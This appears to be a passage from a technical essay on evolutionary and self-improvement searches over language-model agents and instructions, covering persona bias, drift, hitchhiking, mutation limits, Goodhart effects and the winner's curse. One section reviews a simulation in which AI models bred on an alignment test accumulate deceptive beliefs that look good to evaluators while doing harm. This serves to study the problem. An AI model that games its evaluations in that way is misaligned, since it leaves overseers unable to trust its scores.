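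Language models also tend to write flattering descriptions of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas with six models. The more of each persona the model wrote, the more positive the text became. Words such as "love", "proud" and "community" were common, and hardship was mostly missing. This also affected how the personas voted in a simulated 2024 US election. Those with only census data came closest to the real result, and in one experiment the fully model-written ones gave every state to the Democrats.

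*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) finds that more detailed personas leave a model less room to fall back on its default personality, but only when the details are rich and realistic. The paper also warns that profiles the model fills in itself amplify the bias. A ten-word personality gene that a model has rewritten dozens of times is both short on detail and model-written, so the benefit of detail probably doesn't apply to it.

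None of these experiments evolved personality genes, so we can't tell from them how strong the bias would be in such genes. Suzuki and Arita's populations mostly defected, which suggests that any pull towards niceness was too weak to overcome the payoffs. The one hint of a bias in their results is that cooperative populations in different trials ended up with similar wording, while selfish ones varied more. Suzuki and Arita suggest that cooperative personalities may have features in common, but the model may instead have fewer ways of describing a nice person.

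### Every winner has a value for every trait

The fitness function may depend on only one or two traits, but the best individual has a value for all of them, so a reader who looks at the whole genome will nearly always find something remarkable. If eight independent traits have no effect on the score, the chance that the best individual is in the top or bottom tenth of the population on at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

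Some traits have so little effect on the score that selection hardly acts on them. In Sakai and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma games, the four traits other than agreeableness had comparatively little effect on cooperation. If someone bred such agents for their payoffs, the winner's neuroticism would probably be mostly due to chance, even if it seemed plausible that anxious players did well by being careful.

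Parts of a single trait can also go unused. In a population where everybody defects, the entry for "we both cooperated in the last two rounds" is almost never used, so mutation can change it with little effect on fitness. The best individual might then have a forgiving response to a situation it has never encountered.

### How fast drift removes variety

A trait that the fitness function doesn't measure won't stay varied for long. Some agents leave more copies than others by luck, and over time one family line replaces the rest, spreading whatever traits it carries. If a trait has no effect on reproduction, its chance of taking over equals its share of the population, so a trait that 10% of the founders have will take over in 10% of runs.

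Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, gave every agent the same score, switched off mutation and crossover, and counted the generations until all agents were identical. They call this number the noise takeover time. It is shorter when chance more strongly affects which agents reproduce.

With roulette-wheel selection, the initial variety took an average of 205 generations to disappear in a population of 100 agents, 394 in one of 200 and 818 in one of 400. These times are roughly twice the population size, as population genetics predicts. A population of 30 should therefore lose its initial variety in about 60 generations, a small part of a 1,000-generation run. Mutation keeps adding new variety in a real run, but all the agents still share a fairly recent ancestor. If all 30 have the same unusual trait at the end, this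 is therefore closer to one observation than to 30 independent ones.

The selection method also affects the noise takeover time. In ordinary tournaments, where the same agent can fill several places, tournament size had no effect, because when all scores are equal, every agent is equally likely to win, however many take part. In a version where each agent enters exactly k tournaments, the time for 100 agents fell from 396 generations at k = 2 to 254 at k = 4 and 209 at k = 20. Small tournaments of this kind are less noisy because every agent is guaranteed to enter. About 75% of agents leave at least one copy at k = 2, compared with 63% in ordinary tournaments.

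Stochastic universal sampling, a variant of roulette, removes this kind of drift completely. It spaces its picks evenly around the wheel, so agents with equal scores get exactly one copy each. Gulayeva and colleagues ran it for 100,000 generations, and the population never became uniform.

They also found an exception to the rule that larger populations drift more slowly. Exponential ranking sorts the agents by score, with ties broken at random, and makes each rank's chance of reproducing a fixed percentage lower than that of the rank above. When they set this percentage to about 2% and combined the ranking with evenly spaced picks, the noise takeover time fell from 353 generations with 40 agents to 216 with 400. The reductions compound over hundreds of ranks, so a smaller share of agents reproduces in a larger population.

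Equal scores can also occur outside controlled experiments, because VEX's standard way of recording a score clamps it to between 0 and 1, just as the code does with traits. If a researcher's raw scores go above 1, all the agents with those scores tie for first place, and tournaments among them choose winners at random.

### Hitchhiking

Drift is slow compared with hitchhiking. If children are copies of one parent, a mutation that raises the score spreads together with the rest of the genome in which it first appeared. For 50 agents in tournaments of seven, the takeover formula from the previous section gives 2.7 generations for copies of the best agent to fill the population, whereas drift alone would take about 100. If an unrewarded trait becomes universal within the first ten generations, it has probably hitchhiked.

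The unrewarded trait looks just like a rewarded one as it spreads, because it starts rare and quickly becomes common while the average score rises.

Crossover can separate the traits again, but how well it does so may depend on the arbitrary order in which they are listed. When VEX makes a child, it picks a random cutting point in the list of five traits, copies everything before it from one parent and takes the rest from the other. Exploration and precision are neighbours in the list, so they come from the same parent 80% of the time, compared with 20% for exploration and verbosity, which are at opposite ends. If both pairs start with a covariance of 0.6, three generations of random mating without selection reduce it to 0.31 for the first pair and to less than 0.01 for the second. Listing the traits alphabetically would therefore change which unrewarded traits spread along with the rewarded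 ones.

Selection also has trouble separating a useful gene from the genes that accompany it. A program scores whole agents, so a gene's apparent value varies with the agent's other genes. Goldberg, Deb and Clark call this variation collateral noise. They find that it is the largest source of noise in many problems, and they calculate how large a population must be for the better genes to stand out. In a small population, a mediocre gene can beat a better one if it happens to occur in agents whose other genes are good.

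### Correlated response

Biologists have a simple formula for how selection on one trait moves another. The breeder's equation for several traits, which Russell Lande introduced in 1979, is

Δz = Gβ.

Here Δz is the change in each trait's average over one generation. β is the selection gradient, which measures how much a trait raises relative fitness when the other traits stay the same. G is a table of the traits' heritable variances and covariances. For two traits, the equation becomes

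Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂
Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂.

Suppose a researcher scores agents by how many tasks they finish. Diligence raises the score, with β₁ = 0.5, and honesty has no effect on it, so β₂ = 0. Both traits have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6 because the diligent founders also happened to be honest. Diligence then rises by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and honesty rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 even though it earns no points.

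Even a trait that lowers the score can spread this way. If honesty lowers the score slightly, with β₂ = −0.2, honesty still rises by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

Comparing the parents with the rest of the population doesn't reveal the mistake. When children inherit their parents' traits exactly, the parents in the first example are on average 0.3 more honest than the population as a whole. A regression of relative fitness on both traits would correctly give coefficients of 0.5 for diligence and 0 for honesty. But this only works if the researcher has measured the trait that affects fitness. If diligence were missing from the data, the regression would give honesty a positive coefficient even though honesty has no effect on fitness.

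The equation is reliable for only a generation or so, because selection, mutation and crossover all change G. It also assumes that mutation doesn't shift the average. Clamping and language-model rewriting break that assumption, so the shift they cause has to be added to Gβ.

Hitchhiking is one source of covariance, but crossover gradually reduces it. Covariance lasts much longer when one gene affects both traits, and language models can create such links through their associations. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to describe the people behind the answers. They then changed only the answers that measure psychoticism, a scale for traits such as coldness and nonconformity, to give every questionnaire the maximum score on that scale.

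GPT-4o's descriptions changed in ways nobody had asked for. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89%, and that of people with progressive politics from 35% to 98%. With GPT-3.5, the share of non-binary people stayed below 1%, but the share of political centrists fell from 75% to 18%. Amidei and colleagues are mainly worried about stereotyping, but the result also means that selecting agents on one personality score could shift the population's politics. Crossover could not undo this shift, because there is no separate gene for politics to swap.

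### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) that helps separate these cases. He describes a toy containing balls of different sizes and a series of sieves. When a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, fall to the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they get through, but selection *for* smallness only, because size, not colour, determines which balls fall through.

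For evolved agents, the distinction works out like this:

| Why the trait became common | Selection of agents with it? | Selection for it? |
|---|---|---|
| It raised the score | Yes | Yes |
| Agents inherited it along with a trait that raised the score | Yes | No |
| It spread by drift | No | No |
| Mutation kept producing it | No | No |

"The best individual has an honesty of 0.9" is a description that anyone can check by reading the genome. "Honest agents did better in this run" is a claim about selection of honest agents. Supporting it requires records of how many descendants each agent left, preferably from several runs, since drift can produce the same pattern in one. "Honesty helped them do better" is a claim about selection for honesty, and it requires evidence that the score changes when only honesty changes. Papers and press releases often move from the first claim to the third,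 usually with a sentence like "evolution favoured honest agents", which could mean any of the three.

Reading the fitness function doesn't settle the question either, because a score can reward a trait without naming it. If the score is money earned and the other agents stop trading with liars, selection favours honesty. Whether a trait is rewarded therefore also depends on the other agents. In a population that never checks for lies, honesty might not raise the score.

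Jerry Fodor, another philosopher, argued that the distinction gets biologists into trouble when two traits always occur together. If every small ball is green, a record of which balls fell through can't show whether size or colour mattered. But Sober's distinction is about causes, so one can still ask whether a small red ball would fall through, even if the toy doesn't contain any. In a simulation, a researcher can usually test this kind of question by editing one gene and scoring the agent again, whereas biologists often can't produce the animal they would need.

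This is harder when one gene produces both traits, as with psychoticism and politics in GPT-4o's personas, because the researcher would have to edit the finished description instead of the gene. Sometimes a difference in wording makes no difference to behaviour, as with two of Suzuki and Arita's personality sentences that produced the same table of moves. If the sentence with the kinder wording wins, that isn't evidence that kindness improves fitness.

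## How fitness, selection and mutation act together

Selection determines how many children an agent has, and mutation reduces the number that still resemble it. A design spreads only if it leaves more than one faithful copy of itself per generation. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a mutation rate is too high without knowing the tournament size and genome length.

### The mutation limit

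In tournaments of size k, the top agent gets about k copies. If each of its L genes mutates with probability m, a copy escapes mutation with probability (1 − m)^L. Without crossover or elitism, a rare top agent spreads only if

k(1 − m)^L > 1.

With 18 genes, the limit is a mutation rate per gene of about 3.8% for k = 2, 7.4% for k = 4 and 10.2% for k = 7.

In *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with ranking selection*, Cerf (2014) proved a version of this rule for large populations. If the mutation rate is above the limit, a new best agent can be almost certain to disappear quickly. Below the limit, it has a reasonable chance of spreading. With k = 2, 18 genes and a mutation rate of 2.8%, the top agent leaves 1.2 exact copies on average, but about 69% of such agents still die out by chance. A trait's failure to spread is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't raise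 the score.

Under roulette-wheel selection, unlike in tournaments, a bigger lead over the other agents raises the limit on the mutation rate. Cerf (2015), in *The quasispecies regime for the simple genetic algorithm with roulette-wheel selection*, shows that the ratio of the best score to the average score takes the place of k, so the limit falls as the population improves and its average approaches the best score. If the best of the 18-gene agents scores 10 and the average is 5, the limit is again 3.8%, but once the average reaches 9 it is only 0.6%. A mutation rate that worked well at the start of a run can therefore later stop any improvement from spreading.

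Crossover lowers the limit further, because it can also break up a good design. In Cerf's formula, if k = 2 and at least half of the parents cross over, no mutation rate is low enough. The formula assumes the worst case, in which crossover always ruins the design. Once the design is common, many crossovers involve two copies of it and change nothing.

Elitism guarantees that the top agent survives, but Cerf argues that a run can still exceed the limit, because that agent may never become an ancestor of the rest of the population. The best individual of such a run could be an agent that elitism has kept for hundreds of generations while the rest of the population behaves quite differently.

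A mutation rate can also be too low, which makes premature convergence more likely. Cerf recommends keeping k(1 − m)^L only slightly above 1. *Non-Elitist Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) follows similar advice, using k = 8 and a mutation rate equal to 95% of ln k / L. The expression ln k / L approximates the limit for long genomes. For 18 genes, the 95% rule gives 11.0%, just over the exact limit of 10.9%, so short genomes need the full formula.

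Losing the best design can even be useful. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) analyses a problem with a local optimum, where a high enough mutation rate makes some agents leave that optimum and start improving elsewhere.

### Survival of the flattest

The limit depends only on the genes a design needs. Suppose a subtle negotiator scores 10 but needs all 18 genes to be right, while a blunt one scores 7 and needs only three. At a mutation rate of 3.8%, about 50% of the subtle negotiator's children keep its strategy, compared with about 90% of the blunt one's.

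*Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines a type's replacement rate as its fitness multiplied by the share of its offspring without mutations. Under roulette-wheel selection, the type with the higher replacement rate comes to outnumber the other. Here the blunt negotiator's rate is 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 and the subtle one's is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If they start out equally common and their mutated children have fitness close to zero, there are about ten blunt negotiators for every subtle one after ten generations.

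A researcher who looked at the final population would probably conclude that blunt negotiators score higher, although they score three points lower than subtle ones. The highest score on record would still belong to a subtle negotiator, so the best individual and the typical agent would lead to opposite conclusions about which strategy evolution favours.

With tournament selection, changing the tournament size k can reverse the result even if the scores and mutation rate stay the same. When k = 2, the subtle negotiator is right at its mutation limit, so it slowly disappears. When k = 4, it settles at about 46% of the population, and the blunt negotiator dies out because it loses every tournament that contains a subtle one.

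When a lower-scoring type outcompetes a higher-scoring one because it tolerates mutations better, biologists call it "survival of the flattest". The name comes from picturing genomes as places on a map, with height showing fitness. A design that mutations easily ruin sits on a narrow peak, while one that tolerates them sits on a lower, flatter hill.

*Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested the idea with small computer programs that copy themselves, make errors and compete for processing time. Two populations evolved from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the organisms from the low-mutation population ended up copying themselves more than 1.5 times as fast as those from the high-mutation population. The two organisms in each of these 12 pairs then competed directly at a range of mutation rates. The faster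 organism won when mutations were rare, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough.

Wilke and Adami (2003) add in *Evolution of mutational robustness* that in two of the pairs, the eventual loser was more than ten times as fast as the winner. They say they don't really understand what makes a genome robust, though robustness can involve redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions.

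Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the 12 competitions and confirmed the effect under the original conditions. But the mutation rate at which the winner changed depended on the random priorities that the program assigns to organisms at the start. With new priorities for each competition, that rate rose on average from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome. For one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

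These organisms had no fitness function and no tournaments. In *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size*, Aston, Channon and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in a search much closer to the ones that breed agents. They repeatedly drew three individuals and replaced one, usually a low scorer, with a mutated child of the other two. Each genome had 30 sites. Half of the population started on a narrow peak with a top score of 15, and the other half on a broad peak with a top score of 10.

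In populations of 100 individuals with a mutation rate of 1.08% per site, 95% of runs lost the narrow peak within 10,000 generations, but only 52% lost the broad one. The rate had to reach 1.85% before 95% of runs lost the broad peak. Smaller populations lost both peaks at lower rates, and the effect was strongest with 100 individuals or fewer, a common size when each evaluation takes a lot of computation.

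The genetic encoding also matters. In *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, Mehra and Hintze (2024) let the strength of gene interactions evolve. Populations could stay on the higher, narrower peak if fewer genes affected each trait and each gene affected fewer traits, because a mutation then damages less of the agent.

*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* objects to treating "flattest" as the opposite of "fittest". Biological fitness includes everything that helps a type leave descendants, so the flattest type is the fittest when mutations are common. That's fair, but an evolved agent's fitness is only its score, which doesn't include robustness to mutation. If a search produces simple, robust agents, their simplicity may be an artefact of the mutation rate.

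### A score that is correlated with the target

The discussion so far has covered whether high scorers survive. How much of the target concept comes with a high score is a separate question, and the simplest model of it gives fairly reassuring results.

Suppose the score and the target each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have correlation r. An agent with score s then has an expected target value of r × s. The highest-scoring of n randomly chosen agents has an expected score of E(n), which is also the selection intensity of a tournament of size n, so its expected target value is r × E(n).

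With r = 0.5, the best of 50 agents scores about 2.25 and has an expected target value of 1.12. The best of 1,000 scores about 3.24 and has an expected target value of 1.62. The larger search therefore produces a better winner on average, but the gap between score and expected target value also grows, from about 1.12 to 1.62. About one in ten winners chosen from 50 agents is below average on the target, compared with about one in thirty chosen from 1,000.

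The reassurance depends on the errors being well behaved. Suppose that, whatever an agent's real quality, there is a 1% chance that a bug adds 10 points to its score. These are the winner's expected target values, still with r = 0.5 apart from the bug:

| Agents tested | Without the bug | With the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 1.37 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.75 |

A group of 50 often has no agent with the bug, and then a good agent wins. A group of 200 usually has at least one, which wins whether or not it is good, so testing four times as many agents can make the winner worse. A group of 1,000 has about ten agents with the bug, and the best-scoring of these wins, which restores some of the benefit of selection.

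Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed errors can completely cancel the benefit of selection, even if they are independent of the target. If the errors' tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, raising the score required for selection eventually brings the average target value of those selected back down to that of an unselected population.

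Kwa and colleagues also looked at two reward models, which are programs that score language models' answers. The scores were mostly close to a bell curve, which suggests that the errors are too. But the researchers note that in practice the errors are probably not independent of the target.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for errors with very thick tails. The fraction of candidates selected should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and target. A correlation of 0.9 means keeping nearly half of them, and choosing the best of 50 would require a correlation of about 0.9998. Few measures of honesty or cooperativeness come close to that, so under this rule a researcher could hardly ever justify picking a single winner. The rule is far too strict when the errors follow a bell curve.

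The model also fails under extremal Goodhart. In the earlier team example, it would predict that the top scorer's value for reliable help was well above the average of 0.33, but it was 0.

Finally, the model describes a single choice from a fixed group, but evolution chooses again in every generation. If the correlation between score and target is 0.5 before a tournament of seven, it is only about 0.34 among the chosen parents, because they differ less in score while everything else about them varies as much as before. Mutation then adds new agents, among which the correlation may not be the same. The agents that mutation produces therefore affect whether later generations keep getting better at the target.

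### Eicher's simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) combined fitness, selection and mutation in a simulation of AI models that reproduce according to their results on an alignment test, which is meant to measure whether they behave well. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model. Each belief has two numbers, a test signal for how good it looks to the evaluator and a true value for how much good it does. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. This includes honest mistakes that evaluators happen to like, because the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

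Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs. The model's fitness F is the average signal of the activated beliefs, with more weight on strongly activated ones. True value has no effect on reproduction. Softmax roulette-wheel selection picks the parents, so a model's chance of reproducing is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets the selection pressure. A lead of 0.1 in fitness makes a model about 1.1 times as likely to be a parent when β = 1 and about 4.5 times as likely when β = 15.

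The simulation has five levels of increasing complexity, numbered 0 to 4, with 50 runs per setting.

**Levels 0 and 1** have no mutation, and signal and value follow bell curves with correlation ρ. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which is 25% for ρ = 0 and about 10% for ρ = 0.8.

With ρ = 0, the final populations had an average true value of −0.028, and 34.7% of their beliefs were deceptive. With ρ = 1, the average true value was 0.398 and no beliefs were deceptive. These averages roughly match the correlated model, which predicts a true value of about ρ times the score. The test scores were between 0.39 and 0.43 for every ρ, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told how well the test measured true value.

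Selection pressure had little effect on the outcome. Across all values of β, the final true value ranged from 0.174 to 0.227, and the deceptive ratio from 0.190 to 0.214. Without mutation, the search can only choose among the founders, and each founder's good and bad beliefs spread together, as in hitchhiking. Stronger selection mostly produces a winner sooner. In level 1, where Eicher varied β and ρ together, stronger selection was associated with slightly lower true value when ρ was below 0.6, but the effect was too weak to show up in the deceptive ratio.

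**Level 2.** Eicher replaced the single cloud of beliefs with three clusters:

| Cluster | Average true value | Average test signal |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Neutral | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive | −0.7 | 0.7 |

The final deceptive ratio was 0.318 when the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the initial beliefs and 0.553 when it supplied 50%. The 10% is the share of beliefs from one cluster, whereas the 0.318 is the share of all beliefs that have a positive signal and a negative value. Some neutral beliefs count as deceptive even before selection, because the neutral cluster's average value is only just above zero. The rise from 10% to 0.318, which Eicher calls troubling, is therefore partly due to the change of definition.

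The true values suggest that selection did little harm or good here. With equal shares of the three clusters, the average belief starts with a value of about 0.03. The final average was −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.125 between runs.

**Level 3** adds mutation, which swaps some of a child's beliefs for random ones from the whole pool, giving selection new variation to act on. With β = 15, the average test score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. Eicher also tried making each question activate similar beliefs together, which raised the score to 0.992 with mutation but had little effect without it.

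True value didn't improve. With mutation, it averaged −0.058 for β = 1 and −0.083 for β = 15. Eicher interprets the difference as a loss of value under stronger selection, but if runs varied as much as in level 2, a difference of 0.025 between two averages of 50 runs could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that value didn't rise despite a large gain in score.

This result is largely due to how the clusters are defined. Benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, so the test can eliminate neutral beliefs but can't separate benign from deceptive ones. With equal shares of each kind, the correlation between the clusters' average signals and average values is about −0.08. Mutation helped the search find whatever the test rewarded, but the test hardly rewarded value. If the beliefs had come from the single cloud of level 0 with a high ρ, the same mutation would probably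 have raised both signal and value.

**Level 4.** Eicher then tried to improve the test during the run. Dynamic testing replaces old questions with new ones, for example ones that target common deceptive beliefs. Improving evaluators gradually strengthens the correlation between signal and value. The combined version uses both, together with mutation. These are the differences from a baseline without any of the changes:

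| Change | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic testing | +0.010 | −0.060 |
| Improving evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 |
| Combined | −0.006 | +0.122 |

Dynamic testing alone significantly lowered true value. Better evaluators cut the deceptive ratio by 0.044, but the test score fell, and the gain in true value narrowly missed significance after correcting for multiple comparisons. The combined version cut the deceptive ratio by 0.087 and clearly raised true value, while the test score stayed about the same. Mutation alone raised the test score by 0.150, so it seems to supply the better beliefs that an improved test can select.

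Eicher concludes that mutation, better evaluators and dynamic testing work together, and that none of them is enough alone. The results fit this conclusion, but Eicher didn't test the measures in pairs, so mutation and better evaluators might do just as well without dynamic testing.

The more important limitation is that the simulation automatically makes the evaluators' signals more accurate, and can also aim new questions at beliefs with bad outcomes because it has access to every belief's true value. A real evaluator would have to discover how to improve its signals and which beliefs have bad outcomes. The simulation also calculates a model's total value by adding up the values of its separate beliefs, so two harmless beliefs can't be dangerous together, and no belief is ever harmful enough to stop a model from reproducing.

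## Why the winning score is too high

Even if the fitness function measures exactly what the researcher wants, the winner's curse usually makes the winning score too high, though the winner may still be the best agent in the population.

A researcher can tell this fault from a wrong fitness function by scoring the winner again on new tasks of the same kind. A score inflated by luck usually drops, but an agent that won because of badly chosen weights keeps its high score in every retest.

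### Fifty equally good agents

Suppose 50 agents each attempt 16 pass-or-fail tasks, and every agent has a 50% chance of passing each one. The standard deviation of an agent's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16), or 12.5 percentage points. The highest of 50 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best agent's expected score is about

50 + 2.25 × 12.5 ≈ 78%.

Without the bell-curve approximation, the expected winning score is 77%, or 12.4 tasks out of 16. The researcher would report an agent that passes more than three-quarters of its tasks, although it will pass only half of any new ones. The expected score falls to 64% with 64 tasks and 57% with 256, because the excess over 50% halves each time the number of tasks quadruples.

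Elitism can make this worse. Suppose the program draws 16 new tasks every generation but carries the leader forward with its old score, and no agent ever improves. The leader is replaced only when another agent beats that score, so after 20 generations the best score is the highest of about 1,000 and has an expected value of 88%. A graph of the best score would climb from 77% to 88%, which would look like learning. If the program re-scored the leader each generation, the climb would disappear, because the old leader would fall back to about 50% and another lucky agent would replace it.

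Many researchers instead reuse the same tasks in every generation, which makes comparisons fairer and often reduces computation. If the agents are deterministic, re-scoring the leader on those tasks gives no new information, because it passes the same 12 every time, even though it was lucky in which tasks the researcher picked.

Children inherit this kind of luck. Suppose a mutation replaces a random 10% of an agent's answers, and each new answer is right half the time. If an agent passes 12 of the 16 tasks, its child has about a 10% chance of scoring higher. If the leader produces all 50 children in each generation, the best score typically reaches 16 out of 16 in about five generations, even though the winner still passes only half of any new tasks.

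Keeping an old lucky score isn't always bad for the search, though. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, studied a simple search that keeps one parent and replaces it whenever a mutated child scores at least as high. The task was to maximise the number of ones at the start of a string of n bits, and with probability q the evaluator flipped one random bit before scoring. If the search re-scores the parent for every comparison, it becomes impractically slow on long strings unless noise is extremely rare. If it keeps the parent's first score, the expected number of steps is at most about

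(1 + q)n² / (1 − q)².

With q = 10%, this limit is only 36% higher than without noise. A better child can eventually beat a parent's lucky score, but if the program re-scores the parent, one unlucky evaluation can let a much worse child replace it. It may therefore make sense for the program to keep the old score, but the researcher shouldn't report it.

### A model of the lucky winner

The best evidence on the size of the winner's curse comes from language models that rewrite their own instructions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) treats this process as selection with noisy scores. The loop is an evolutionary search with a population of one instruction, the incumbent. In each generation, a model writes four new versions of the incumbent, and the program scores them on a selection set of n test items. If the best version beats the incumbent, it replaces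 it.

Hu and Tang split the measured gain of candidate k into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + c + η.

The true gains follow a bell curve with mean μ, the proposal bias, and standard deviation s, the proposal spread. A negative μ means the average rewrite does harm. The term c is an error that all candidates share, because the program compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. The term η is the candidate's own error, with standard deviation e.

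The shared error doesn't affect which candidate comes first. Of the winner's lead over the average candidate, the expected real fraction is

h² = s² / (s² + e²),

which has the same form as the real part of a parent's lead in a noisy tournament. If the items are new, the winner's measured gain is too high by an average of

(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ,

where κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates (1.03 for four and 2.25 for 50). In the example with 50 equally good agents, s = 0, so none of the lead is real and the excess is 12.5 × 2.25, or 28 points. For a less extreme case, suppose four rewrites have a spread of 7 points and an error of 6. Then 58% of the winner's lead is real, and its gain is 4.0 points too high. Sixteen times as many items would cut the error to 1.5 points and the excess to 0.3.

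That is the excess before the loop decides whether to accept the winner, and accepting only apparent improvements increases it, especially when most changes are harmful. A change that really lowers accuracy by one standard error has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, its measured gain is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. In the experiments, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the incumbent.

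Reusing the items can also make the loop reject real improvements. If the incumbent's score is 10 points too high, an accurately scored rewrite that is 5 points better looks 5 points worse, and the loop rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It also blocks many harmful changes.

The model was accurate on average for changes accepted in the first generation, before any items were reused. With 16 items, the measured gains were 9.1 points too high, and the model predicted 9.0. For particular models and tasks, however, its errors were as large as six points. Gains from changes accepted later, against an incumbent that the loop had already selected on the same items, were only 5.2 points too high, while the model for new items predicts 9.7. That fits lock-in, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

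### The pre-registered study

Hu and Tang then wrote down five hypotheses before running a larger study. They used two small Qwen2.5 language models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In TREC, the model sorts questions into 50 types. In Banking77, it sorts bank customers' messages into 77 types, and in GSM8K, it solves grade-school maths problems. They ran each combination eight times with different random seeds, for 20 generations per run, and also measured accuracy on 600 held-out items.

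These are the average results, in percentage points, for greedy loops, which accept any apparent improvement:

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | The same, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
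| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was the clearest result, though on Banking77 it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The other hypotheses had less support. More items clearly increased the real gain on TREC but not on GSM8K. An earlier exploratory study had suggested that loops with 16 items would make the model worse on Banking77, but the average change was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7. The score on the selection set rose by 12.5 points in those runs, even though the model did not measurably improve.

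The last two hypotheses concerned stricter acceptance rules. Under the first rule, the loop picked the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. Under the second, the loop accepted a rewrite only if its expected true gain, calculated from a pilot study's estimates of μ and s, was positive. With 16 items, loops with these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below the greedy loops, and neither difference was significant. Loops that used the McNemar test, a conventional and even stricter significance test, accepted only three changes in 32 runs. They missed 7 points of real gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12 with the larger one.

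Drawing a new selection set every generation would prevent lock-in, but that isn't obviously an improvement, because an incumbent with a lucky score can be useful when it is hard to replace. In an exploratory comparison on TREC with 64 items, loops with new sets accepted 33 changes in three runs, compared with 16 for loops that reused one set, but their real gain was lower, at 14.4 points against 21.3. This agrees with the proof by Antipov and Doerr, though three runs are weak evidence and the loops with new sets also had fewer valid rewrites to choose from.

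### More search, higher scores

The curse also affects more elaborate searches. GEPA, one of the methods that Borthwick and colleagues compared with RoboPhD, keeps a pool of instructions and returns the one that scores highest on a validation set. Hu and Tang ran it five times per setting with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, each scoring one answer.

| Task | Validation items | Gain on the validation set | Real gain |
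|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| TREC | 256 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Banking77 | 256 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| GSM8K | 256 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 validation items, about half of the apparent gain on TREC was real, and almost none of the apparent gain on Banking77 was. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so these figures don't discredit them.

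The real gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. Testing an instruction on a small validation set takes fewer evaluations, so the same budget allowed about ten times as many attempts at a better instruction, which seems to have made up for the poorer choices between them. In longer runs of 2,250 evaluations, the gain measured on 16 TREC items rose to 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. A small set can therefore be a sensible choice for finding a better instruction, even though its score is a very poor measure of the gain to report.

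This advantage disappears when the large and small sets are used to choose among the same candidates. MIPROv2, another system for improving instructions, writes its candidates in advance and then searches among them. On TREC, its real gain was 11.4 points with 256 items and 5.8 with 16.

The false part of the gain matters most when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang restarted their loop from an instruction that was already good. Over eight runs with 16 items, scores appeared to rise by an average of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while the real changes were −1.5 and +0.2.

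### Stricter acceptance or a corrected report

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, is more optimistic about strict acceptance rules. The PACE test compares a candidate with the incumbent on the same items and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate for each remaining item. The stake grows by 50% if only the candidate is right and halves if only the incumbent is right. The loop accepts the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20.

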